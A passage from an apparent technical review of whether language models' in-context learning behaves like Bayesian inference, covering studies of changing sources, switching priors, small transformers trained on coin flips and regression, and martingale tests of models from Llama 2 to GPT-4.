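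A prompt is a different kind of document, made of independent examples that share one concept. It might read "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and the model has to infer the concept to answer "Polish". The joins between examples make this harder, because a real biography rarely goes from a nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model can still infer the concept. If the tokens within each example favour the shared concept over every other concept by more than the joins can count against it, the shared concept's posterior probability approaches 1 as examples accumulate, and the model's top answer becomes the best one available.

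Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by a factor of 20, and each join can favour the rival by a factor of at most 5. The odds then improve at least fourfold per example, so ten examples give odds of about a million to one. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

The theory assumes that the concept never changes within a document or a prompt. The hidden states can change, so order matters, and a concept could include regimes among its states. But the rules for moving between states stay fixed, and old evidence about them keeps its full weight. If a user gave 20 examples of one task and then switched to another, and each example multiplied the odds in favor of its task by the same factor of four, the ideal predictor would need 20 examples of the new task to return to even odds.

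Xie and colleagues also assume that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, but they tested networks that fit it only approximately. They trained these networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, except when training used only one concept. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training.

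Two other results show the limits of the log-loss argument. Networks with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out documents but were 81% and 85% accurate on prompts. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, had a slightly higher loss but reached 96% accuracy. The proof weights each sequence by how often it occurs in training, so it hardly constrains forecasts for rare sequences. Prompts were rare in this artificial text, and long lists of coin flips are probably rare in ordinary text.

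Rearranging the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Even an ideal predictor trained on these documents could show some effect of order, because it would treat the joins as evidence.

### Conditions for reaching the mixture

The proof identifies the best predictor but doesn't guarantee that training finds it. According to Genewein and colleagues, a model learns the Bayesian solution only if some setting of its weights can represent that solution and training reaches that setting. They also prove that a model without memory generally can't represent the solution.

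Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. A memoryless model must give the same forecast at a given position whatever came before. Its best forecast is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit per flip. The mixture identifies the coin within a few flips, and its loss then averages 0.72 bits per flip. Over 1,000 flips the memoryless model loses about 277 bits more, and making its network larger would not reduce this gap. Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to models that see only a fixed number of recent items, although these can come much closer to the mixture's loss.

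To predict a single coin, the memory has to hold only two counts, but if the coin may change at any time, it has to hold a weight for every possible run length. A network too small to store all these weights might learn a simpler rule, such as discounting older observations, that forecasts nearly as well.

The variety of the training data also matters. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of up to 16 pairs of inputs and noisy outputs. In each sequence, a hidden list of eight coefficients related the inputs to the outputs, and the network had to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. The coefficients came from a finite set of training tasks, so the best predictor on the training data was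 a Bayesian one that considered only those tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks came close to the Bayesian predictor that assumes only those tasks can occur, and they did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression, the Bayesian solution when any coefficients are possible. Past a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data brought them closer to ridge regression, although their training loss stayed above the achievable minimum. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because the networks departed from the prior in the training data. Their forecasts were still close to those of a Bayesian predictor with a broader prior.

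Raventós and colleagues lowered the threshold by penalising large weights more heavily and raised it by making the networks larger. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports that, with intermediate numbers of tasks, networks first approached ridge regression and then reverted to a solution specialised to the training tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues found both general and specialised solutions in two further settings, and explained the reversal as a trade-off between simplicity and training loss. The general solution is simpler, so training favours it early, but the specialised one has a lower training loss and replaces it if training lasts long enough. The time this takes grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

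A network trained on data with a 10% switching rate does not necessarily learn a general 10% prior on switching. If the data contain only a few patterns of switching, it may learn those patterns instead. For example, if every regime lasts exactly 50 flips, a capable model can learn to expect a change after the fiftieth flip and at no other time.

Changing the set of tasks during training is different from changing the task within a sequence. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) varied the set of tasks during training and found that networks moved to the general solution with fewer tasks at a time. But each sequence still had a single task, so this training gave the networks no reason to expect the task to change partway through a sequence.

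### What ordinary text contains

Feder and Urbanke expect the Bayesian account to fail where the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Nobody can list the sources behind a large collection of text or say how much of it each one contributed, but the statistics of the text can still indicate whether forgetting would help a predictor.

Uses of the same word tend to cluster in text. *Beyond word frequency* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2009) studied about 200 million words from an online discussion group on evolution and creationism. "Theory" and "also" each appeared about once every 820 words, but uses of "theory" were much more clustered. The paper's fitted formula gives a chance of roughly 1 in 400 that the next word is "theory" if it was last used 100 words ago, and 1 in 1,300 if it was last used 1,000 words ago. For "also", the chances are about 1 in 650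 and 1 in 900. If the text were shuffled, the chance would be about 1 in 820 for either word at every distance.

A word can occur in bursts even if the source of the text doesn't change. Altmann and colleagues reproduce these bursts with a stationary model in which the chance of a word depends only on the distance since its last use. A model with switching topics could also produce bursts. When the two explanations give the same forecasts, training on next-word prediction doesn't require a network to distinguish them.

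Clarkson and Robinson measured the benefit of forgetting in *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache*. They started with a simple model that predicted each word from the previous two, then raised the probability of recently used words. They measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits, on a varied collection of British English.

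| Treatment of earlier words | Perplexity | Bits saved per word |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 165.52 | – |
| Last 500 words, equally weighted | 144.73 | 0.19 |
| All earlier words, with decaying weight | 141.75 | 0.22 |

The best decay rate corresponded to a discount factor of about 0.995, or a memory of about 200 words. The exact memory length mattered little. Extending the equally weighted window from 500 to 2,000 words raised the loss by less than 0.01 bits per word.

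Clarkson and Robinson also combined the decaying memory with a mixture of models for different topics, weighting each topic by how well its model had predicted the whole text so far. This reduced perplexity to 115.86. The best predictions therefore drew on individual words mainly from the last few hundred words, but on much older evidence about the topic. Niesler and Woodland likewise found in *Modelling Word-Pair Relations in a Category-Based Language Model* (1997) that a word's influence on the chance of a related word decays with distance towards a constant level.

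These studies measure text, not what a large language model learns from it. Genewein and colleagues remark that documents often switch topic without notice, but they don't measure how often. How such features affect a model's forecasts for a bare list of flips or prices is conjecture:

- **Topic changes.** Headings announce many of them. A model might learn to discard old evidence after such a cue and to expect little change without one.
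- **Ordered lists.** Text contains many alphabetical and numerical lists, in which the next item continues the order. HHHHHTTTTT could be the start of one. Suppose one in 1,000 eleven-item records is a sorted list in which every number of heads is equally likely, and the rest come from single coins with uniform priors. After these ten items the probability of a sorted list is 19%, and the forecast for heads falls from 0.5 to 0.41.
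- **News.** Journalists tend to report a figure when it has moved. A model trained on their articles could come to expect more trends and breaks than a complete record of the same figures would justify.
- **True randomness.** Long records of coin flips or dice rolls are probably scarce in text, so a model's forecasts for them may depend heavily on what it learned from other kinds of sequence.

### Invented randomness and later tuning

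People make up some of the "random" sequences that appear in text. Suppose 80% of the flip records in a training set come from writers who invent the flips and change sides 60% of the time, and the rest come from fair coins. After five heads, the probability that the record is real is 38%, and the probability of another head is 0.44. The model would therefore favour tails, although neither kind of source has changed. That forecast would be correct for this training set but wrong for a user who flips a real coin. The wording of a prompt could also affect the forecast, since laboratory logs and short stories contain different proportions of real flips.

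After the first round of training, developers usually tune a language model to follow instructions. Part of this tuning is more next-token training on example conversations, so the log-loss argument applies to these too. If users in those conversations often correct themselves or change the task, the tuned model may learn to give recent messages more weight. Whether this carries over to coin flips is also conjecture.

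Tuning by reward works differently. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* gives the solution for a common method, which maximises reward while penalising distance from the original model:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.31 after HHHHHTTTTT, and developers reward it with 1 point for each correct guess. The average reward is then 0.69 for tails and 0.31 for heads. With β = 0.1, the odds on tails rise by a factor of about 45, from 2.2 to 1 to about 100 to 1. The tuned model would answer tails 99% of the time, even if nothing it had learned about coins or swaps had changed. Its output probabilities would no longer be forecasts, and a researcher who read them that way would greatly overestimate how strongly it expected a change.

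## Small models trained on known sources

Without a list of the sources that produced a language model's training text, nobody can compute what an ideal predictor trained on that text would forecast. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing the source themselves. They choose how often a coin's bias changes and how it varies, generate many sequences, and train a small network to predict each next item. Because they know the prior, they can compute the Bayesian forecast and compare the network's predictions with it.

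Comparing a network with the ideal predictor separates two kinds of regret. Even the ideal predictor loses some bits while it learns each coin's bias and notices each switch. Any further loss is due to the network. In a simple example with fixed coins, Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1, then tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the network with the narrower training lost 2.293 fewer bits than the other. The two matching Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits, so the narrower training helped the network almost exactly as much as the narrower prior helped the Bayesian predictor.

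### Coins with hidden switches

Genewein and colleagues applied this design to coins that change without notice. Each regime has a coin with a new bias, and the network sees only the flips. The experiments used four patterns of switching:

- **Regular:** every regime has the same length.
- **Random lengths:** each regime lasts a random number of flips, up to a maximum.
- **Halving:** switches follow the prior of Partition Tree Weighting, which repeatedly halves the sequence.
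- **Any division:** switches can fall anywhere, with the probabilities that Willems's method assumes.

Exact Bayesian algorithms exist for the halving and any-division patterns. For regular switches, the networks were compared with a KT estimator that is given the time of every switch and restarts its counts there. The halving pattern is especially useful here because half of its sequences contain no switch, although the average is four switches per 256 flips. A network trained on it therefore has to infer whether the coin has changed as well as when.

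Genewein and colleagues trained transformers and several recurrent networks, including LSTMs. A recurrent network compresses the past into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access every earlier flip directly. They trained each type from ten random starting points and measured its average regret on 10,000 sequences of 256 flips.

The best network of each type came close to the ideal predictor for its training pattern, except that the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error on the halving pattern. On the any-division pattern, every network matched the Bayesian algorithm almost exactly, whatever its starting point. With regular switches, the networks learned to predict each switch perfectly and did as well as the estimator that received the switch times. Because they had learned the schedule during training, their forecasts could change before the first flip of the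 new coin.

That knowledge is specific to the training pattern. Genewein and colleagues tested networks trained on the halving and any-division patterns on regimes of random length between 1 and 256 flips. Such sequences average about 1.7 switches, which are no more likely to fall at midpoints than elsewhere. The any-division networks performed much like the exact algorithm for their own training pattern. The halving networks did slightly better than exact Partition Tree Weighting, but this advantage tended to be smaller for networks that had fitted the halving pattern better. Small departures from the training prior happened to help on a source that the prior did not suit.

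Networks trained on 256 flips of the halving pattern still gave reasonable forecasts on sequences of up to 4,096 flips, but their regret relative to the ideal predictor grew. Part of the increase comes from the prior, which depends on sequence length. A switch after flip 128 has a prior probability of one half in a sequence of 256 flips, but only 1/32 in a sequence of 4,096. A network that still used one half for the longer sequence would therefore discard the first 128 flips too readily. In a separate test, networks trained on 32 flips did worse on both shorter and longer sequences than networks trained at those lengths.

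### How a transformer could weigh possible changes

We can't tell how a network produces its forecasts just from the fact that they are good. Dudley and colleagues addressed this problem by proving that a transformer can carry out the Bayesian calculation for a source that changes once. Their source produces pairs of inputs and noisy outputs. A list of coefficients relates each output to its input, and a new list replaces the old one at an unknown point.

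A small example with one coefficient shows what the transformer has to compute. The output is twice the input for two pairs and minus the input for the next two:

| Pair | Input x | Output y | Total of x² | Total of xy | Total of y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The construction uses two parts that every transformer has. Attention heads collect information from earlier positions as a weighted average, and feed-forward layers do calculations at a single position. The work proceeds in three stages:

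1. **Running totals.** One attention head gives every pair so far the same weight, which produces averages of x², xy and y². A feed-forward layer multiplies these by the number of pairs to get the totals.
2. **Isolating a segment.** For each candidate change point, another head fetches the totals as they stood at that point. A feed-forward layer subtracts them from the latest totals. For a change after pair 2, this leaves 5 for x², −5 for xy and 5 for y².
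3. **Weighing the candidates.** Further feed-forward layers estimate the coefficients for each segment, compute the probability of each candidate, and average the forecasts with those probabilities as weights.

Ignoring the prior, which pulls estimates towards zero, the best coefficient for a segment in the example is its total of xy divided by its total of x². This gives −1 for the last two pairs, which is correct, but 0.5 for all four pairs, which fits neither regime. Judging the fit also requires the total of y². If the change came after pair 1, the best single coefficient for the other three pairs would leave a squared error of 20, whereas a change after pair 2 would leave no error.

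The published proof sketch omits the fit of the pairs before each candidate change from the weights, on the ground that it cancels between candidates, but in general it doesn't. With four pairs, for example, a change after pair 3 fits the last pair as perfectly as a change after pair 2 fits the last two, and only the fit of the earlier pairs shows that pair 3 is too late. The error is easy to repair because the running totals already contain the missing information.

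The number of attention heads grows with the number of candidate change positions, but the number of layers doesn't. A transformer built for a change somewhere between positions 10 and 20 needs 11 heads to fetch the totals, while one built for a change at a known position needs only one. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a trained network works this way.

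### What knowing the time of a change is worth

In the experiment that revealed hedging, Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 30 pairs. The change came at a random position from 10 to 20 in training and always at 12 in testing, so a network that always placed the change in the middle of the range would do badly. They gave different networks different amounts of information and averaged the errors over 5,000 test sequences.

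| What the network receives | Before the change | First pair under the new rule | Later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Higher error | Very large error | Several pairs to recover |
| The range, 10 to 20 | Higher error | Very large error | Several pairs to recover |
| The exact time, from the start | Lowest error | Error of a forecaster with no data on the new rule | Learns the new rule from new pairs only |
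| The exact time, once it has passed | Higher error | Very large error | Matches the fully informed network |

The network that received nothing did about as well as the one that received the range, because its training data had already taught it the range. Both had to hedge against a change of rule. Suppose such a network has learned the old rule exactly from ten pairs, and that rule predicts 5.5 for the eleventh output. There is a 1 in 11 chance that the eleventh pair follows a new rule, whose expected output is zero, so the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 5. Hedging adds 0.25 to the squared error if the rule has not changed, and reduces the expected squared error by 5.25 if it has. Weighted by the probability of each case, hedging reduces the expected squared error by 0.25.

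The longer no change appears, the more reason the model has to hedge. If the first 12 pairs clearly follow the old rule, the chance that the thirteenth follows a new one is 1 in 9. After 20 such pairs, the twenty-first would be certain to follow a new rule.

Hedging this lightly gives little protection when the change arrives. The three networks without advance information then made errors almost ten times the baseline level. The networks given only the range of possible change points closely followed the Bayesian average over that range, so most of this error came from uncertainty about when the change would occur.

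When the new rule was roughly the negative of the old one, a network given the time of the change matched the best predictor, which reuses the old data with the sign reversed. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the two rules are unrelated.

The results carried over to dynamical systems, in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus noise. In training, the matrix changed anywhere from state 15 to state 25. The test sequences had 40 states, and the matrix changed after state 17. This problem is harder because the network has to learn a whole matrix from a few steps. A network that was given no information about the change tracked the Bayesian average over change points, and one that was given the exact time of the change matched a predictor that fits each regime separately.

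In all these tests, every training sequence contained exactly one change within a known range, so the networks only had to work out when the source changed. Advance knowledge may also help outside these tests, since Dudley and colleagues improved a pretrained model's disease and financial forecasts by giving it the dates of policy events.

### Gradual drift

Many sources change a little at every step. Qin and colleagues studied prompts in which the coefficients relating inputs to outputs drift. Each coefficient is its previous value times a persistence φ, plus a small random step. With φ = 0.95, the correlation between a coefficient and its own past halves about every 14 examples. (Like the coin that someone swaps at random, this source can be stationary even though old evidence expires.)

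Qin and colleagues compare two simplified kinds of attention. Linear attention adds up the contributions of all earlier examples regardless of age. Gated linear attention applies the discount rule, shrinking those contributions by a factor γ at each step. (The paper writes λ for the discount factor and γ for the persistence.) They prove that, for a given discount factor and a suitable starting point, an idealised form of training reaches the best possible weights.

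Under simplifying assumptions, the best discount factor is below 1 when the coefficients drift. In the main experiments, each prompt had 100 examples with ten coefficients, and the random steps had a variance of 0.01. For a persistence of 0.95, the formulas imply a squared error of about 0.98 for linear attention without discounting and about 0.67 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always forecasting zero gives 1.03, so linear attention without discounting is only slightly better than ignoring the prompt.

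Qin and colleagues also ran two standard engineering methods for tracking drift, least mean squares (LMS) and recursive least squares (RLS). The table compares their results with values calculated for long sequences from the same set-up.

| Persistence | Always forecasting zero | LMS | RLS | Gated attention with the best discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 (factor 0.74) |
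| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 (factor 0.79) |
| 0.925 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 (factor 0.87) |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.67 (factor 0.90) |
| 0.975 | 2.03 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.07 (factor 0.93) |

The best memory length increases as the drift slows. The comparison with the engineering methods is less informative because each method used one fixed setting at every rate of drift. Recursive least squares (RLS), for example, used a discount factor of 0.98, which gives it a memory of about 50 examples. That is much too long for the faster drifts.

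Qin and colleagues describe the discount as a learnable preference for recent data, but in their experiments they used one discount factor for the whole prompt and found the best value by trying several. The results therefore show that a network benefits from a suitable preference for recent data, but not that training would find it. In practical versions of gated attention, training does set the gates, which can vary from token to token. Adding more layers reduced the error further. Qin and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that different layers track drift at different speeds.

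Qin and colleagues also replaced the attention in GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 117 million parameters, and tuned it to classify film reviews as positive or negative from examples in the prompt. The version with a discount factor of 0.9 was more accurate and more confident than the one without discounting. They attribute this to changes in real-world data. But every example in the prompt sets the same task, so the improvement may have another cause, such as giving more weight to the words of the review being classified.

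### Recent examples can matter more when nothing changes

Preferring recent examples can be right even if the rule never changes. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as successive temperature readings do, but one fixed rule produces all the outputs.

Similar inputs carry overlapping information. For linear attention, with a final input unrelated to the earlier ones, Letey and colleagues found that a correlated prompt of ℓ examples is worth an independent prompt of

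ℓ × (1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

examples. Here ρ is the variance of the noise when the signal's variance is 1, and k₂ measures the correlation among inputs, with 1 meaning none. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and the correlation between inputs shrinks by a constant factor with each step of distance. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 examples are worth about 62 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.8, they are worth only about 24. The formula applies when correlations die out over a small part of the prompt.

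The effect reverses and errors fall when the final input resembles the examples just before it, because the outputs for similar inputs are a good guide to the answer. Standard transformer attention, which can give more weight to examples that resemble the current input, benefited much more than linear attention. A network with standard attention may therefore rely mostly on the latest examples without assuming that the rule changes. A researcher who finds that recent examples have more influence also needs to check whether those examples are more similar to the current input.

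### Networks that have never seen a change

Feder and Urbanke trained transformers only on sources that never change, then changed the source during testing. Each token in their main test stands for a pair of symbols, each with eight possible values. The two symbols follow separate Markov chains, each with its own matrix of transition probabilities. After 256 tokens, they replaced either one matrix or both, without signaling the change to the network.

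One experiment compared a two-layer transformer with a Bayesian predictor whose prior matches the process that generated the training sources, and which therefore assumes that sources never change. The regrets below are for the token after position 1,024, in chains whose next symbols are fairly predictable.

| Matrices replaced after 256 tokens | Transformer | Bayesian that assumes no change |
|---|---|---|
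| None | 0.066 bits | 0.062 bits |
| One | 0.239 bits | 0.236 bits |
| Both | 0.416 bits | 0.417 bits |

The transformer recovered as slowly as the Bayesian predictor. At the end of the test, 768 of the 1,024 tokens came from the new matrices, but neither predictor had learned to give less weight to the 256 from the old ones. On unchanging sources of this kind, a predictor that starts with no data has a regret of about 0.1 bits after 725 tokens. A predictor that discarded the old tokens at the switch would therefore have had roughly a quarter of the regret of these two.

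Feder and Urbanke instead highlight that replacing both matrices adds about twice as much regret as replacing one, as expected when the two chains are independent. The transformer's extra regret was 0.173 bits for one new matrix, which predicts 0.345 for two, and the measured value was 0.350. This agreement shows that the network treats the two chains separately. However, any predictor that handled the chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling, no matter how quickly it adapted. The evidence for slow recovery is the direct comparison of 0.416 with 0.417.

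A coin experiment shows how much recovery depends on the rest of the prior. Feder and Urbanke gave the two networks described at the start of this section a coin that lands heads 20% of the time for 128 flips and 80% afterwards. For the network trained only on those two biases, the ideal forecast stays near 20% until the heads catch up with the tails. Each flip changes the odds between the two biases by a factor of four, and after 128 flips there are about 77 more tails than heads, so catching up takes about another 128 flips. Until then, the regret is about 1.2 bits per flip. A Bayesian with a uniform prior starts adjusting its forecast immediately but never fully catches up, because it averages the two regimes.

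| Regret after 256 flips | Switch after 64 flips | Switch after 128 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bias training: network | 0.001 | 0.598 |
| Two-bias training: Bayesian | 0.000 | 0.569 |
| Uniform training: network | 0.080 | 0.276 |
| Uniform training: Bayesian | 0.081 | 0.280 |

When the switch came early, the two-bias predictors had recovered completely by flip 256, while the uniform ones were still averaging in the flips from before the switch. The uniform network stayed within 0.009 bits of its Bayesian counterpart throughout. The two-bias network differed from its counterpart by up to 0.17 bits around flip 228, when it was adapting slightly sooner than the Bayesian predictor. By then, slightly under half of all the flips had been heads, which almost never happens in a long run from either training coin, so training had included hardly any similar sequences.

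Feder and Urbanke predict that language models will also adapt to a shift as slowly as a Bayesian who assumes that shifts never happen. That would follow if the training documents contained no such shifts. Real documents change topic, so whether the prediction holds depends on how often they do and on whether the model treats a shift in new data like a change of topic.

### Inferring the kind of source

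A network that receives data from both fixed and changing sources has to infer which kind produced a given sequence. Feder and Urbanke tested this sort of inference with three families of fixed sources, all with 64 possible tokens. In one family, each token stands for a pair of symbols from separate chains. In another, what follows one token gives almost no information about what follows a different token. In the third, some tokens are common in every context, so data about one context help predict what follows in others. The training data drew equally on the three families, and nothing identified which family a sequence came from.

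In two training runs, four-layer transformers came within 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits of the ideal mixture of the three families after four tokens. Not knowing the family adds only 0.18 bits to the ideal predictor's total loss over the first four predictions. The corresponding figure for two-layer networks was 0.21 bits.

Even unlimited data can fail to show which family a matrix came from, because the second and third families can both produce most of the same transition matrices. This doesn't harm the forecasts, since the family adds no useful information once the matrix is known. The uncertainty would matter if the two families implied different later changes.

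Feder and Urbanke also used the third family to measure how learning from the order of tokens affects a network's loss. They trained one transformer on ordinary sequences and a matching one on the same sequences with every token after the first shuffled, so that the second could learn how common each token was but not what tended to follow it. On test sources where order carried no information, the network trained on ordered sequences lost only 7 to 9 bits more than the other over about 1,000 tokens. When each token strongly affected the next, it lost about 700 bits fewer.

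None of the three families includes a source that changes. The closest test of fixed against changing sources is the halving pattern of Genewein and colleagues, where half of the sequences come from a single coin. Near-optimal regret on that mixture means any failure to tell fixed sources from changing ones adds little to a network's regret.

### Matching forecasts and hidden beliefs

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* calls a transformer "Bayes-filtered" if each of its training sequences comes from a hidden task, which is drawn from a prior before the sequence begins. The paper warns that even if such a transformer's forecasts equal the Bayesian ones, it can hold different beliefs about the task.

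Suppose one predictor assigns probability one to a coin being fair, and another assigns equal probability to the coin having two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of one half on the first flip. But the first predictor gives two heads in a row a probability of one quarter, while the second gives it one half. Generating long sequences from each would reveal the difference, because the first would produce a mixture of heads and tails and the second would produce all heads or all tails.

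The paper's method for recovering a network's prior from an empty prompt can also recover its posterior from a prompt with data. For a network trained on coins of every bias, a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros produced continuations whose frequencies closely followed the correct posterior distribution. In a regression task with eight training rules, the method also recovered the correct posterior on familiar prompts. On prompts from new rules, the results matched neither a predictor limited to the eight rules nor one that allows any rule. Either the network's posterior differed from both, or the method had failed. The method requires the network's output to behave like data from an unchanging source, at least in the long run, and nobody has verified this for these networks.

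Differences in how a network responds to change can be equally hard to see in its average loss, since a model with the wrong switching rate may lose only a fraction of a bit per record. Testing on sequences that all contain a switch would be more likely to expose this error than testing on typical sequences. Feder and Urbanke write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." A network might instead follow a simple rule that imitates the Bayesian forecast only where training examples were common.

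How closely the networks matched the ideal predictor also depended on their size and training. When Feder and Urbanke hid how tokens stood for pairs of symbols, two-layer transformers had regrets of 0.13 to 0.14 bits after 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.038 for the ideal predictor. Eight-layer networks with four times as much training reached 0.040. The largest network in these experiments had 26 million parameters, and some comparisons rest on a single training run.

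The sources must be simple enough for researchers to compute the ideal forecast. Genewein and colleagues expect their results to extend to richer data but call this speculative. Richer data could make changes easier to detect, since a single frame may be enough to identify a video game, while one flip gives little information about a coin's bias. But most real data has no exact Bayesian forecast, so researchers could measure how well a network predicts but not how much better it could have done.

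## Tests of whether language models ignore order

Researchers can check whether a language model's forecasts are consistent with each other even when they have no ideal forecast to compare them with. Anyone who believes that one fixed source produced all the data must make consistent forecasts, whatever prior they started with.

### The martingale property

Suppose a forecaster treats coin flips as exchangeable and has seen a record D. The continuations "heads, then tails" and "tails, then heads" must then be equally probable. Adding the probability of "heads, then heads" to each gives

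P(next flip is heads | D) = P(the flip after that is heads | D).

The same swap works for any later flip, so the forecast for the next flip equals the forecast for every later one (the martingale property).

Each new flip still changes the forecast. After two heads, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives another head a probability of 3/4. The forecast rises to 4/5 if the third flip is heads and falls to 3/5 if it is tails. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probabilities the forecaster gave to heads and tails, is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as before the third flip.

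Researchers test a language model by putting the observed data in the prompt, sampling the next item from the model's forecast, adding that item to the prompt and repeating. They generate many such continuations and check whether the average differs between early and late items.

Falck and colleagues, who ran the first such test on language models, use the example of a clinical trial to explain why it matters. A company plans to compare a new headache drug with ibuprofen in 100 patients. After 50 patients, it has a language model generate data for the other 50 many times, and uses the results to decide whether to continue. The order of the patients carries no information, by design. If the model fails the test, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's data first or last.

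### Results for models up to GPT-4

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. The prompts described the source, for example as "independent, identically distributed tosses of a coin" with an unknown bias. Most tests used 200 continuations, with the observed data reshuffled for each. In one check, the researchers compared the average of the first half of the continuations with that of the second half. In another, they examined whether a generated item was more closely related to the next item than to later ones, which can't happen if the items are exchangeable.

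The models received 50 flips of a coin that landed on 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When they generated 25 more flips, most models passed both checks, but GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3 often failed. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more flips. When Llama 2 and Mistral received 100 flips and generated 1,000 more, their forecasts drifted steadily towards 1.

Longer continuations make the test harder to pass because the first check becomes more sensitive and the model has more chances to make a mistake. For the coin with a bias of 0.7, the check can detect a drift of about 0.025 in 25 flips and about 0.013 in 100. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it makes at least one in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations.

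The prompt contained 100 draws from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and the models generated 50 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test, but GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.711, although the prompt gave the variance as 1. A Bayesian who accepted the prompt would have produced numbers with a variance slightly above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance. When the true mean was 0, models often passed the test if the continuations were short.

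One test gave the models 80 patient records for a made-up disease, which affected 70% of patients with a symptom and 30% of those without it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the test.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models became more certain. Each continuation gives an estimate of the coin's bias, and the estimates vary less as the model becomes more certain. For a fixed coin, four times as much data should roughly halve this spread. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian pattern.

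GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall. They were also the only models tuned to follow instructions, and such tuning can distort output probabilities. Training the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 records of coin flips improved its results, but it still failed some checks.

### A Bayesian who expects switches also fails

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian, but their results rule out only Bayesian predictors that assume exchangeability.

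Suppose a source alternates between a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time, with a 5% chance of a switch before each flip. A forecaster knows all this and is 90% sure that the next flip will come from the first coin. The forecast for heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.70. Each further step into the future multiplies the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9. For the flip ten places later, the forecast is therefore

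0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

This forecaster follows Bayes' rule exactly but still breaks the martingale property. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* covers a similar case without switches, in which the predictor must infer a Markov chain's fixed transition probabilities. Records with the same first item and the same number of each kind of transition are equally probable, but other reorderings can change a record's probability.

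If half the observed flips are heads, the first check can miss a model's assumption of symmetric switching, because the average forecast starts near 0.5 and stays there. The second check can detect it. In the example, two neighbouring flips are both heads about 31% of the time, compared with 27% for two flips ten places apart.

However, a 5% switching rate doesn't fit the coin results. With that rate, a forecast that starts at 0.70 would drift by about 0.09 between the two halves of a 25-flip continuation, well above the 0.025 that the check can detect. A switching prior with these two coins would pass on 25 flips and fail on 100 only if the rate were roughly 0.1% to 0.5% per flip. Accumulated mistakes could also produce this pattern.

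| Observed deviation | Could a switching prior explain it? |
|---|---|
| Coin forecasts drift on long continuations | Yes, if switches are rare |
| Forecasts drift steadily towards 1 | Only if new coins land on 1 more often than the observed coin does |
| Uncertainty shrinks too slowly | Yes, because old flips say less about future ones |
| GPT-3.5 is overconfident after a few flips | Not by itself; the prior would also have to favour coins close to fair |
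| GPT-3.5's numbers vary too little | Not if only the mean can change, since that adds variance |

Even where a switching prior fits, it has to outweigh the statement in the prompt that the flips were independent draws from one coin. A Bayesian could distrust such statements if they were often wrong in the training text, but nobody has tested whether that explains the failures.

### The code-length reply

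Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models break exchangeability but argue that it is more useful to ask how much log loss this adds. Log loss is the length of the code needed to record the data using the model's forecasts, so they measure the added loss in bits.

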